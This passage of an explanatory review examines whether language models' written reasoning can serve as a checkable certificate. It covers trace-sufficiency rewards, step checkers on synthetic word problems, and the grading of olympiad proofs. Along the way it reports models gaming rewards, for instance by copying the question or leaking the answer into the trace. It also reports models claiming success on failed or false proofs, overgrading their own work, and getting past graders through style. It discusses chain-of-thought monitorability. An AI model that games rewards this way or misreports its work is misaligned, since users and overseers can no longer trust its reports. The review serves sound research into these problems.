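Models with 1.5 billion parameters ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. Sufficiency was generally higher with seven billion parameters, but causal importance stayed close to zero on some tasks. The two readers, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4o-mini, gave almost the same sufficiency scores (a correlation of 0.97).

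### Geometry steps and matrix plans

One geometry problem is to find the orthocentre of a triangle, the point where its three altitudes meet. After training, both scores rose, and Qwen2.5-3B wrote out slopes, the equations of the lines and the calculation of where they cross, so a reader can redo each step.

In the matrix task, the model has to apply a list of operations to a small grid of numbers. In one trace from outcome-only training, the model lists the operations without ever showing a grid: remove the third column, replace every 8 with a 6, remove the second row, replace every 5 with a 2, then mirror the grid several times. A reader who wants to check the final grid has to carry out every operation, which means solving the whole problem. The model became more accurate on this task, but both scores fell.

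The difference does not depend on the subject alone. An appendix on the other models describes geometry traces that got worse, ending as an instruction to use "the formula for the orthocenter" with letters in place of the coordinates. (The text attributes them to the 3B model, but the context suggests the 1.5B one.)

### A few worked examples, or an added reward

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, and had o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, write solutions as if teaching a student. Their own model learned to imitate these traces, without the final answers, before the outcome-only training began. The scores at the end of training were approximately as follows:

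| Worked examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30 per cent without examples to between 50 and 63 per cent with the larger sets. On the matrix task, the model now wrote out the grid after each operation. Even two or eight examples had a large effect on sufficiency. That is very few for learning a task, so the model may already have been able to write such steps but had no incentive to do so.

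The second remedy needs no worked examples. It adds one of the two scores to the reward for a correct answer:

reward = outcome + α · SR, or reward = outcome + β · CIR.

Weights of 1 worked best. Rewarding either score generally also raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome-only training. Three further runs with the causal reward supported this, but Yu and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs with the sufficiency reward. On tasks where the model started with almost no success, neither reward reliably helped it find correct answers.

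A model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace. Yu and colleagues therefore also computed a stricter score, for which they removed paraphrases of the question from the trace before the reader saw it. This score rose too, so copying does not explain the whole improvement.

In one task, the model trained with the sufficiency reward had to find the fewest swaps that would make the ones and zeros in the string 11111000000 alternate. It wrote that each of the two possible patterns needs 10 swaps, then concluded that the minimum is −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". Three swaps are enough if any two characters may change places. For a problem from the board game Go, its whole trace was "Black should capture the stone at F5." The program deletes only exact copies of the answer, so a trace can still give the answer away in another notation.

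The causal reward increases when a model does badly after its trace is cut short, so training on it may make the model worse at answering early without improving its reasoning steps. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose related scores for traces and advise developers not to train on them, because a measure can lose its value once a model learns to maximise it.

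### Why a sufficient trace may not be a certificate

The sufficiency score measures how clearly a trace points to an answer, even if the reasoning is unsound. Its formula compares the reader's two predictions with each other, not with the correct answer. Under its instructions, the reader must also follow the trace exactly, use no outside knowledge and return the answer that the other model gave, so it can't object to a mistake. The sneaky solution to the paint problem in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment would pass easily, because a reader that accepts its false division will arrive at its wrong answer whether or not it sees the question.

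Correct answers can also rest on false steps. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. They illustrate the improvement with a trace about the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5.

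The trace describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), and gives its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. A reader who follows the trace will recover the right answer, but the argument proves nothing about the region because two of these corners lie outside it.

Yu and colleagues call their measure permissive because a trace can score well without containing every necessary step. They are more confident that a low score shows a trace is vague. That fits the low-scoring traces they print, but a valid certificate could also score zero. The coefficients 1 and −1 prove that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, yet a reader who sees only the coefficients cannot recover 53. An NP verifier receives the question along with the witness, so the witness doesn't have to repeat it.

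A certificate can prove an answer correct even if it had little causal influence on that answer. Amit and colleagues' model wrote each divisor before the coefficients that proved it correct, so the coefficients could not have influenced the divisor.

### The argument that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning

A more direct test is to give a reader the problem and the trace and ask whether the steps are correct. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used such a test in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They argue that rewarding correct answers also makes logically accurate and complete traces more common.

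The argument concerns a training method called GRPO, which Yu and colleagues also used. It compares each answer's reward with the average for a batch of answers to the same question, and makes the better ones more likely. Let p be the share of traces that are correct. Let α be the probability that a correct trace leads to a right answer, and β the same probability for an incorrect trace. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is

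μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

On average, correct traces earn (1 − p)(α − β) more than μ, and incorrect ones earn p(α − β) less, so each update tends to favour correct traces if α > β.

Suppose a fifth of the traces are correct, and correct traces reach the right answer with probability α = 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability β = 0.3. The mean reward μ is then 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42. On average, the reward is 0.48 above μ for correct traces and 0.12 below it for incorrect ones. But any trace that reaches the right answer gets a reward 0.58 above μ, even if its reasoning is incorrect. Incorrect traces produce 0.24 of the 0.42, or 57 per cent of all right answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce flawed reasoning when a model's biases happen to lead to right answers.

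Wen and colleagues tested the claim on Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it given outcome-only training. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. They also required the same attempt to have a correct reasoning trace. An eight-billion-parameter model judged each trace three times, and they checked some of its judgments on difficult problems by hand.

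On two recent years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K at large enough K. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead for every K up to 1,024. Many of the original model's right answers came from faulty reasoning. For example, in a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the original model wrongly treated the rhombus as a square and still got the correct answer, 480.

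The advantage was less clear on two easier collections, Math-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. In their own training run, Wen and colleagues found that the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the earliest steps. Late in the run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

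### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict depends on the gap between α and β. If a model can solve a matrix puzzle without written steps, a vague trace will accompany a right answer about as often as a careful one does. The gap is then close to zero, so training does little to favour careful traces. This would explain why Yu and colleagues' scores were low on the tasks where direct answers did as well as reasoning. On a hard competition problem, a false derivation seldom leads to the right number, so the gap is wide. Yu and colleagues' results on MATH, where both scores rose, fit this account.

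The two groups also agree on when outcome rewards are likely to fail. In Wen and colleagues' analysis, a model whose early traces are poor first needs examples of good reasoning, and Yu and colleagues found that a handful of examples helped. The claim that outcome rewards encourage correct reasoning therefore holds only if such reasoning noticeably improves the model's chance of a right answer.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to rate the reasoning behind a model's correct answers during training. The ratings rose early for questions that the model was learning to solve, but stayed low for many that it never learned to solve reliably. An average over all questions could hide these low ratings.

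The measures can also move in opposite directions. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), models learned to rate image quality, with a reward for matching human ratings. Training made their written reasoning more useful for predicting the ratings, but the models could come to rely on it less.

### From small models to larger ones

Qwen2.5-3B is much smaller than the systems most people use, but larger models also write steps that do not affect their answers. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that cutting a trace short often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models. This makes sense if larger models can solve more problems without writing anything down.

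Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, repeated the test on Qwen3 models, which are trained to reason before they answer. They made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32 per cent of cases, and when it did, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The tasks included choosing among four options and picking a tool, which may be easier to settle early than a long calculation.

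In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mainly tested recall, they could read the final answer from the model's activations long before it appeared in the trace. On difficult science questions, the models seemed to be working out the answer as they wrote. Stopping once the answer was clear saved up to 80 per cent of tokens on the easy questions and up to 30 per cent on the difficult ones, with similar accuracy.

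Whether Yu and colleagues' finding applies to a large model therefore probably depends on how hard the task is for that model. More tasks will be easy for a stronger model, and its traces on those tasks may become less informative. A reader may still find those tasks hard, and would then need a certificate even though the model could solve them without writing one.

The evidence is more encouraging on tasks that are hard for the model. Emmons and colleagues tested five reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on questions chosen to be difficult, and looked only at correct answers. Another model rated each trace's "coverage", meaning whether it contained all the reasoning the user would need to reach the answer. Average scores ranged from 95 to 99 per cent. These models date from 2025, and Emmons and colleagues expect that changes in training or design could lower the scores.

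Coverage is a better stand-in for a certificate than sufficiency in one respect, because the rater sees the question. But it still doesn't require every step to be valid. In one of the rater's sample cases, a trace correctly calculates that a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4 has a hypotenuse of 5, then rejects this result and uses "Newton's law of triangles" to get 2.92. The trace gets full marks because its final answer is 5, though the reader has to work out which calculation is right. Emmons and colleagues also scored the models' internal traces, but many users see only a summary, which may leave out the steps that earned the high score.

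## Synthetic word problems in which a program checks every step

The language model that Emmons and colleagues used to rate the traces could give full marks to one that contradicted itself. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace valid when each step is correct under the rules of its subject and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. It recommends testing this mechanically where possible, instead of judging whether the steps look plausible. Ordinary prose seldom allows a mechanical test, so in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues used word problems written by one program, with solutions that another program could check at every step. They trained small models only on valid solutions, but on the longest problems nearly a third of the models' right answers still came with invalid traces.

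### A generator that keeps the working

The problems come from iGSM, a generator that Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Physics of Language Models* to imitate grade-school mathematics. It first sets which things contain which, such as habitats containing animals and animals containing organs. Then it selects up to four inputs, possibly including a random number, for each quantity. Finally, it writes the problem, with one sentence for each stated quantity, and shuffles the sentences.

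Because the text comes from this plan, the generator has a record of every quantity and what it depends on. All arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts), so that a model doesn't fail merely because the numbers are large. The length of a problem is the number of operations in its shortest solution. Ye and colleagues estimate that problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution patterns, even ignoring names and numbers, which is too many for a small model to memorise.

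Puduppully and colleagues illustrate the format with a problem about manatees:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea. (The ileum is part of the intestine.)
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

How many organs does a salt marsh have? The solution has five steps, each of which gives a quantity a letter and computes it.

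| Quantity | Inputs | Value modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| w, ilea per manatee | none | 18 |
| A, manatees per marsh | w | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Q, salivary glands per manatee | A | 21 |
| m, organs per manatee | Q and w | 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16 |
| z, organs per marsh | A and m | 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14 |

No sentence in the problem defines the last two quantities, so the solver has to know that ilea and salivary glands are organs, and that the marsh's organs are those of its manatees. The walruses are irrelevant to the answer. A reader who receives the five steps can compare each one with the problem instead of having to work all this out from "14" alone.

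### What the checker accepts

The program splits a model's trace into steps and applies four checks:

1. The trace defines every letter before using it.
2. Each quantity uses exactly the inputs in the generator's record.
3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

A trace that passes all four is valid. The program compares the final answer with the true one separately.

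The third check would catch an arithmetic error such as 21 × 16 = 15. It would miss a step that computed the organs per manatee as A + w instead of Q + w, because A and Q are both 21, so the sum is still 21 + 18 = 16 and the final answer is still 14. The second check rejects that step because the record lists Q, the number of salivary glands per manatee, whereas A is the number of manatees. If each manatee had 5 salivary glands, A + w would still give 16, but the right total would be 5 + 18 = 23, which leaves 0.

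The checker is arguably too strict here. The first sentence of the problem makes Q equal to A, so a careful reader might accept A in place of Q.

The checker is too lenient about operations, because it checks which quantities a step combines but not how the step combines them. If the last step of the manatee solution added A and m instead of multiplying them, the trace would still count as valid, and the answer would happen to be right, since 21 + 16 = 37, which is 14 modulo 23. If the fourth step subtracted w from Q, the trace would also pass, even though m would be 3 and the answer would be 17, which is wrong.

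One of the trained models made a mistake of this kind. An enclosure had 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with none and 1 lizard with 8, for a total of 20 bones. The model swapped the bone counts for the crocodiles and the lizard, so it calculated 12 + 56 + 0 = 68, which is 22 modulo 23. The checker accepted the trace.

The checker also can't save anyone work, because the record it needs already determines the answer. Researchers can use the checker to measure how often a right answer comes with a valid derivation, but a user with a new question has no such record.

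### Problems longer than any in training

Puduppully and colleagues trained GPT-2-type networks with 124 million parameters from scratch. Each network saw about 51 million problems with at most 15 operations. In the standard version, every problem came with a valid solution with no unnecessary steps. They tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each level.

On a mixture of familiar lengths, the model got practically every answer right. These are the results at fixed lengths:

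| Operations | Right answer | Right answer with valid trace | Share of right answers with invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 53.2% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

On problems of familiar length, a right answer almost always came with a valid trace. This changed on longer problems, and testing the model only at familiar lengths would not have revealed it.

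At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces. The program could not parse 352 of them. One, for example, used a capital U after defining only a small u. Another 14 had faults such as using a letter in the wrong order, and none contained an arithmetic error. The remaining 384, or 51 per cent, passed every check that uses only the trace. To find their faults, a reader would have had to compare each step with the problem.

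A valid trace was still good evidence that the answer was right. At 23 operations, 94 per cent of answers with valid traces were right, compared with 32 per cent of those with invalid traces. A user who rejected every answer with an invalid trace would have discarded almost a third of the right answers and kept about 6 per cent of the wrong ones.

Accuracy varied between training runs. A second run of the same recipe solved only 47.3 per cent of the longest problems. The share of right answers with invalid traces was more stable, at about 32 per cent in both runs and 29 per cent after twice as much training.

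A more serious doubt is whether the models were as good as they could have been. Ye and colleagues reported that their own model gave a right answer with a valid trace on 76.8 per cent of problems with 23 operations, almost twice the 39.7 per cent that Puduppully and colleagues achieved with the same recipe. If both papers' checkers accept the same traces, at most 23.2 per cent of the right answers from Ye and colleagues' model could have had invalid traces. The gap between right answers and valid traces may therefore be smaller in a model that is better at long problems.

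### How a wrong step leads to a right answer

Most of the 384 traces that only a comparison with the problem could expose had a step with the wrong inputs. There were 377 of these, and the answer survived for different reasons:

| What happened to the error | Traces |
|---|---|
| The wrong input had the right value, or the step gave the right result anyway | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
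| The wrong value affected later steps, but the answer still came out right | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |

In one problem, each stork has 7 more thalami than each owl has organs. The trace instead adds 7 to the number of cells per owl. The numbers of organs and cells per owl both happen to be 0, so the result is right.

In another, the trace calculates that a wildlife park has 15 animals instead of 6. A second park has 5 more zebra paddocks than the first park has animals, and the answer depends only on the difference between those two numbers. That difference is 5 either way, so the error cancels.

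Invalid steps lead to right answers unusually often in iGSM, because there are only 23 possible values and multiplying by zero can cancel a long chain of mistakes. About 15 per cent of the problems have the answer 0. With ordinary numbers, a wrong input would more often make the answer wrong, so fewer right answers would rest on invalid steps. But many questions that people ask, such as yes-or-no questions, have even fewer possible answers, so a bad argument can easily reach the right one.

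Some of the 234 traces in the first row may also rest on substitutions that the problem justifies, like A for Q. The breakdown does not separate these from coincidences, like the owl's cells. The 31.6 per cent is therefore an exact measure of what this checker rejects, but only an estimate of how often a right answer came with a bad argument. That estimate is inflated by the checker's strictness, though it also misses some bad arguments because the checker does not check operations.

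### Training on traces from other problems

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces that could not be valid. In one version, each problem came with the right answer but a trace from another problem. In others, they shuffled together all the tokens in the opening sentences of the correct trace and left the rest intact. They trained another model to answer without any trace.

| Training trace | Mixture of familiar lengths | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
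|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

None of the traces from the shuffled or swapped models passed the checker.

One problem for the model with swapped traces was about a shark's bones. A bass has 11 of one bone, and the shark has as many of another. The model's trace defines the ingredients of canned peas, the chicken wings in canned broth, and the ingredients of canned broth each as 0. It then gives the correct answer, 11.

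This model's 82 per cent accuracy owes much to short problems. Nearly half of the problems in the mixture need four operations or fewer, and the model solved almost all of those. At 15 operations it did little better than a program that always answers 0. The model that wrote no trace did at least as well at every length, so the irrelevant traces did not help. They show only that a model can learn to write fluent working while finding the answers to short problems in some other way.

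The shuffled traces did help. With 30 per cent of the sentences shuffled, the model solved three times as many problems with 15 operations as the model without a trace. With 10 per cent shuffled, the small differences from the standard model were well within the variation between runs. (Because the jumble always ends at the end of a sentence, this setting actually shuffled about 21 per cent of the tokens.)

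One trace from the 30 per cent model begins with a jumble of word fragments, letters and numbers. The first readable step sets T = B = 13, and a later one adds 1 to K = 22. The trace never properly defines B or K, but both values are right, which suggests that the model could still use the jumble to keep track of the values it needed.

A reader would have to work out B and K from the problem. In another trace by the same model, the first readable step is Z + l = 5 + 14 = 19. The model should have used 19 instead of 5, and the correct result is 10. All the arithmetic after that is correct, and the model answers 19. Such traces greatly improved the model's accuracy, but these two look equally trustworthy, so neither can serve as a certificate.

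### The same experiment in mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, which preceded the work on iGSM, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The trace was a log of the standard search algorithm A*, and a program replayed it to check whether each move was legal. Again, validity fell on problems longer than those in training. Among correct routes, the share with a valid log dropped from 88 per cent at training lengths to 52 per cent for the longest mazes.

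But swapped traces worked much better for mazes than in iGSM. Models trained on logs from unrelated mazes found about as many routes as models trained on the right logs, and sometimes far more. On one type of maze, they solved 89 per cent, while models trained on the right logs solved 56 per cent. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that a longer word problem needs more calculations in sequence, while the unfamiliar mazes in the earlier work had different layouts but the same grid size. A model that can't do a long calculation in one go needs to write down the intermediate results.

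An invalid log also matters less to someone checking a route, because the route is its own certificate: one can follow it and see whether it hits a wall. The number of organs in a salt marsh can't be checked this way, so if the trace fails, the reader has to solve the whole problem to check the answer.

### Steps that the question does not need

A good certificate should also be short. Ye and colleagues found that their models almost never computed quantities the question didn't need, and took this as evidence that the models planned their solutions. But the training solutions had no unnecessary steps either, so the models could have been imitating them. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on solutions that computed every quantity in the problem. Only 40 per cent of its solutions to 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9 per cent for the standard model.

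They also kept the text of a problem and changed the question. If the manatee problem asked only for the salivary glands, the organs would become irrelevant, but a model might go on to calculate them anyway, because in training the question was always about the end of the chain. At 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of right answers with unnecessary steps from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent. In problems with more irrelevant sentences, the share rose from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the answer to the original question.

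This shows that the models partly relied on how the questions were posed. But more than 90 per cent of the traces still had no unnecessary steps after the question changed, so the result is not strong evidence that the models were unable to select what they needed. Extra steps don't make a trace invalid, but they give the reader more to check.

### What the models' training rules out

The models in the iGSM experiments learned by imitating complete solutions, so models can give right answers with invalid traces even when they aren't trained on outcomes alone. Training that rewards only right answers may make this more common in some cases. When Valmeekam and colleagues added such training, accuracy on one type of maze rose from 56 to 89 per cent, while the share of correct routes with valid logs fell from 81 to 43 per cent. In their other group of models, validity hardly changed.

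The results also do not show whether the traces were faithful. The shark's 11 bones clearly did not come from the canned broth, but an invalid trace can still contain values that the model used, as the jumbles did. A valid trace does not settle the question either, because the model without traces solved every problem of up to four operations. A model that writes a perfect four-step derivation might therefore have been able to give the answer without it. Ye and colleagues could tell from their models' activations, before the first step of the solution, which quantities the models were going to need, so the models do some of the work before they write any of the solution.

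Puduppully and colleagues caution against applying their percentages to large commercial models, which write freely and have seen far more varied text. Freer writing would also be harder to check. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) moves toward checking such writing, using similar synthetic problems. Its program converts a free-form solution into a graph of quantities and dependencies, then compares the graph with the true one. The program has to interpret each sentence, and if it misreads one, it could reject a valid solution or supply a link that the writer left out.

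## Competition proofs in prose, graded by people and models

Puduppully and colleagues' program needed a record of the true solution to check the steps of a word problem. Mathematicians write proofs for readers who have no such record. A complete proof leads from the assumptions to the conclusion in steps small enough to check one at a time. It can also certify claims that have no other short witness, such as the claim that every number of some kind has a certain property. A proof comes closer to being a certificate than any other ordinary text, but no fixed program checks it, so its soundness depends on what each reader demands before accepting a step.

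In mathematical olympiads, which are contests for the strongest school students, graders read each proof and mark it from 0 to 7, giving partial credit for real progress.

### A proof that never uses the word "odd"

Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) concerns two positive integers k and d. It asks for a proof that for every large enough odd number n, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are all greater than d. (If n is 5, the base is 10, and 5³ = 125 has the digits 1, 2 and 5.) Here is a short attempt:

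1. Since nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ, it has at most k digits. Number their positions i = 0, 1, …, k − 1 from the right.
2. Let r be the remainder of nᵏ on division by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹. The digit in position i is the whole part of r/(2n)ⁱ.
3. Both nᵏ and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ are multiples of nⁱ⁺¹, so r is too. Hence r is at least nⁱ⁺¹.
4. The digit is therefore at least the whole part of nⁱ⁺¹/(2n)ⁱ = n/2ⁱ.
5. If n is greater than 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1), this is greater than d in every position.

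The gap is in step 3. Zero is a multiple of nⁱ⁺¹, so the writer has to rule out r = 0. If r were 0, then (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ would divide nᵏ, so 2ⁱ⁺¹ would divide nᵏ⁻ⁱ⁻¹, which is impossible because a power of an odd number is odd.

One sentence repairs the proof, but that sentence is the only place where the argument needs n to be odd. Without it, the same five steps would "prove" the result for even numbers, for which it is false. For example, if n is 100 and k is 2, the base is 200, and 100² = 10,000 = 50 × 200 has the digits 50 and 0. A grader who knows the result can easily supply the missing sentence without noticing, and so accept an argument that the text doesn't contain.

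### Right answers and unsound proofs in 2025

By early 2025, leading models matched the best human competitors in contests that ask only for a final number. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also write proofs in *Proof or Bluff?*. They began within hours of the 2025 USAMO problems' release and eventually gave eleven models four attempts at each of the six problems. Two judges with olympiad experience graded every solution.

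The best model, an update of DeepSeek-R1 released after the contest, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or fewer, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The most common fault was flawed logic, including unjustified steps. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". QwQ correctly found that the answer to one problem was all even numbers, then gave its final answer as 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer.

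Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem. The models' answers almost always included a claim of success, so a reader could not use these claims to tell good proofs from bad ones. The models of the time also could not grade proofs reliably. Even with a marking scheme and a correct solution for comparison, o3-mini gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human judges.

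### Scores in 2026

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 98 per cent on that year's USAMO. A jury of three models graded the solutions first, and people then reviewed them. The reviewers found the proofs by GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, easier to follow than those of other models. Some open models left out important details, and others wrote long paragraphs that were hard to untangle.

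In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe an open system they built from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The system works in prose throughout. Official graders at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gave it 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

A model that scores well on proving true statements may still claim to prove false ones. Dekoninck and colleagues altered statements from recent research abstracts to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 objected or admitted that it had no proof in 72 per cent of cases. GPT-5.4, which scored 95 per cent on the USAMO, did so in only 38 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 in under 5 per cent. In the other cases, the models claimed to have proved the false statement.

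### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade and to prove

Many proof problems have no final answer that a program can check against a reference, so training that rewards only correct final answers can't be used on them directly. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a grader first and used its scores as the reward for writing proofs.

They collected 17,503 problems from an online olympiad forum and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The grader sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It lists the faults it finds and then gives a score s′. If the experts' score was s, its reward is

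1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward does not depend on the list of faults. If the experts gave a proof 0, the grader earns the full reward for a score of 0, even if the fault it describes does not exist. To fix this, Shao and colleagues trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, on written criticisms that experts had scored. It judges whether the faults the first grader lists are real and justify that grader's score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

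The average rating of the grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the grader had been trained to earn high ratings from it. Ratings from a fresh panel of experts would have been stronger evidence that the criticisms had improved.

The next step was to train a model to write proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked it to assess its own proof in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the grader could easily find flaws. They therefore rewarded both the proof and the self-assessment:

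reward = 0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (value of the self-assessment).

The value of the self-assessment is 1 − |s′ − s| again, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of it. Here s′ is the score the model gives itself and s is the grader's score. If the meta-verifier gives its top rating, the rewards are as follows:

| Grader's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
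| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model with a failed proof earns a higher reward if it admits the failure, and a higher one still if it fixes the faults before answering. But this incentive applies only to faults that the grader finds. If the grader misses a gap and gives the proof a score of 1, a model that reports the gap and scores itself 0.5 gets a reward of at most 0.88, while a model that doesn't mention the gap can get 1.

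As the proofs improved, the grader needed harder examples. Shao and colleagues ran it several times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to throw out invented faults. If enough of the remaining criticisms gave the lowest score, the proof received that score, and if none remained, it received 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment, but a proof whose faults the grader always missed would have entered the training data labelled as perfect.

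For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then revised the best ones in the light of the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts marked the highest-scoring proof for each problem:

| Contest | Fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
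| Putnam 2024 (US undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 118 of 120 points |

The highest human score in that Putnam competition was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own work. Both results are encouraging, but they cover only 24 problems, and the contests' official juries did not mark the proofs. For the 2025 Putnam, Dekoninck and colleagues combined the same search procedure with another DeepSeek model. The official jury, which knew that a model had written the solutions, gave this system 86 per cent, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

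### How often graders are wrong

People who grade proofs disagree too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO to produce 48 proofs. Two annotators gave the same mark to 58 per cent of the proofs, and marks within one point of each other to 85 per cent. None of the twenty models tested agreed with the expert marks as closely as the annotators agreed with each other.

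Dekoninck and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from the 2026 USAMO, where their jury of models and the human reviewers gave almost every solution the same score. The reviewers worked after the jury had finished, which may have influenced them. Deliberately inserted errors may also be harder to spot than the mistakes models make on their own. The individual jurors were less reliable than the jury. People and GPT-5.4 both gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions 47 per cent, but Claude gave them 59 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66 per cent.

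*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared two leading models with four smaller open ones on olympiad proofs that experts had already graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 77 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 88 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Almost all of the difference between the two groups came from soundness. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs about 13 percentage points more often than the leading ones, but rejected correct proofs only about 1 point more often. They also changed their verdict more often when asked about the same proof again.

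How well a model grades proofs depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) gave the same 30-billion-parameter model different grading prompts. With the most lenient prompt, the model accepted nearly every correct proof, but only 18 per cent of the proofs it accepted were correct. With the strictest, 58 per cent of the accepted proofs were correct, but the model rejected 13 per cent of the correct proofs.

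A grader can also score well without following the mathematics. On one collection of proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle" and accepts any other proof that contains a line of three dashes. The rule was right 65 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. Models often fail at geometry, and the models that wrote the best proofs happened to separate sections with dashes.

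Training graders by reinforcement learning may partly teach them such habits. With one prompt, the training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23 to 54 per cent. But on problems with a known numerical answer, the share of accepted solutions with the right number rose only from 60 to 63 per cent. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the grader had become stricter and had mainly learned to spot badly written proofs, such as those with missing justifications. If so, a prover could get its proofs accepted more easily by improving their style than by finding better arguments.

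### Telling a grader not to fill the gaps

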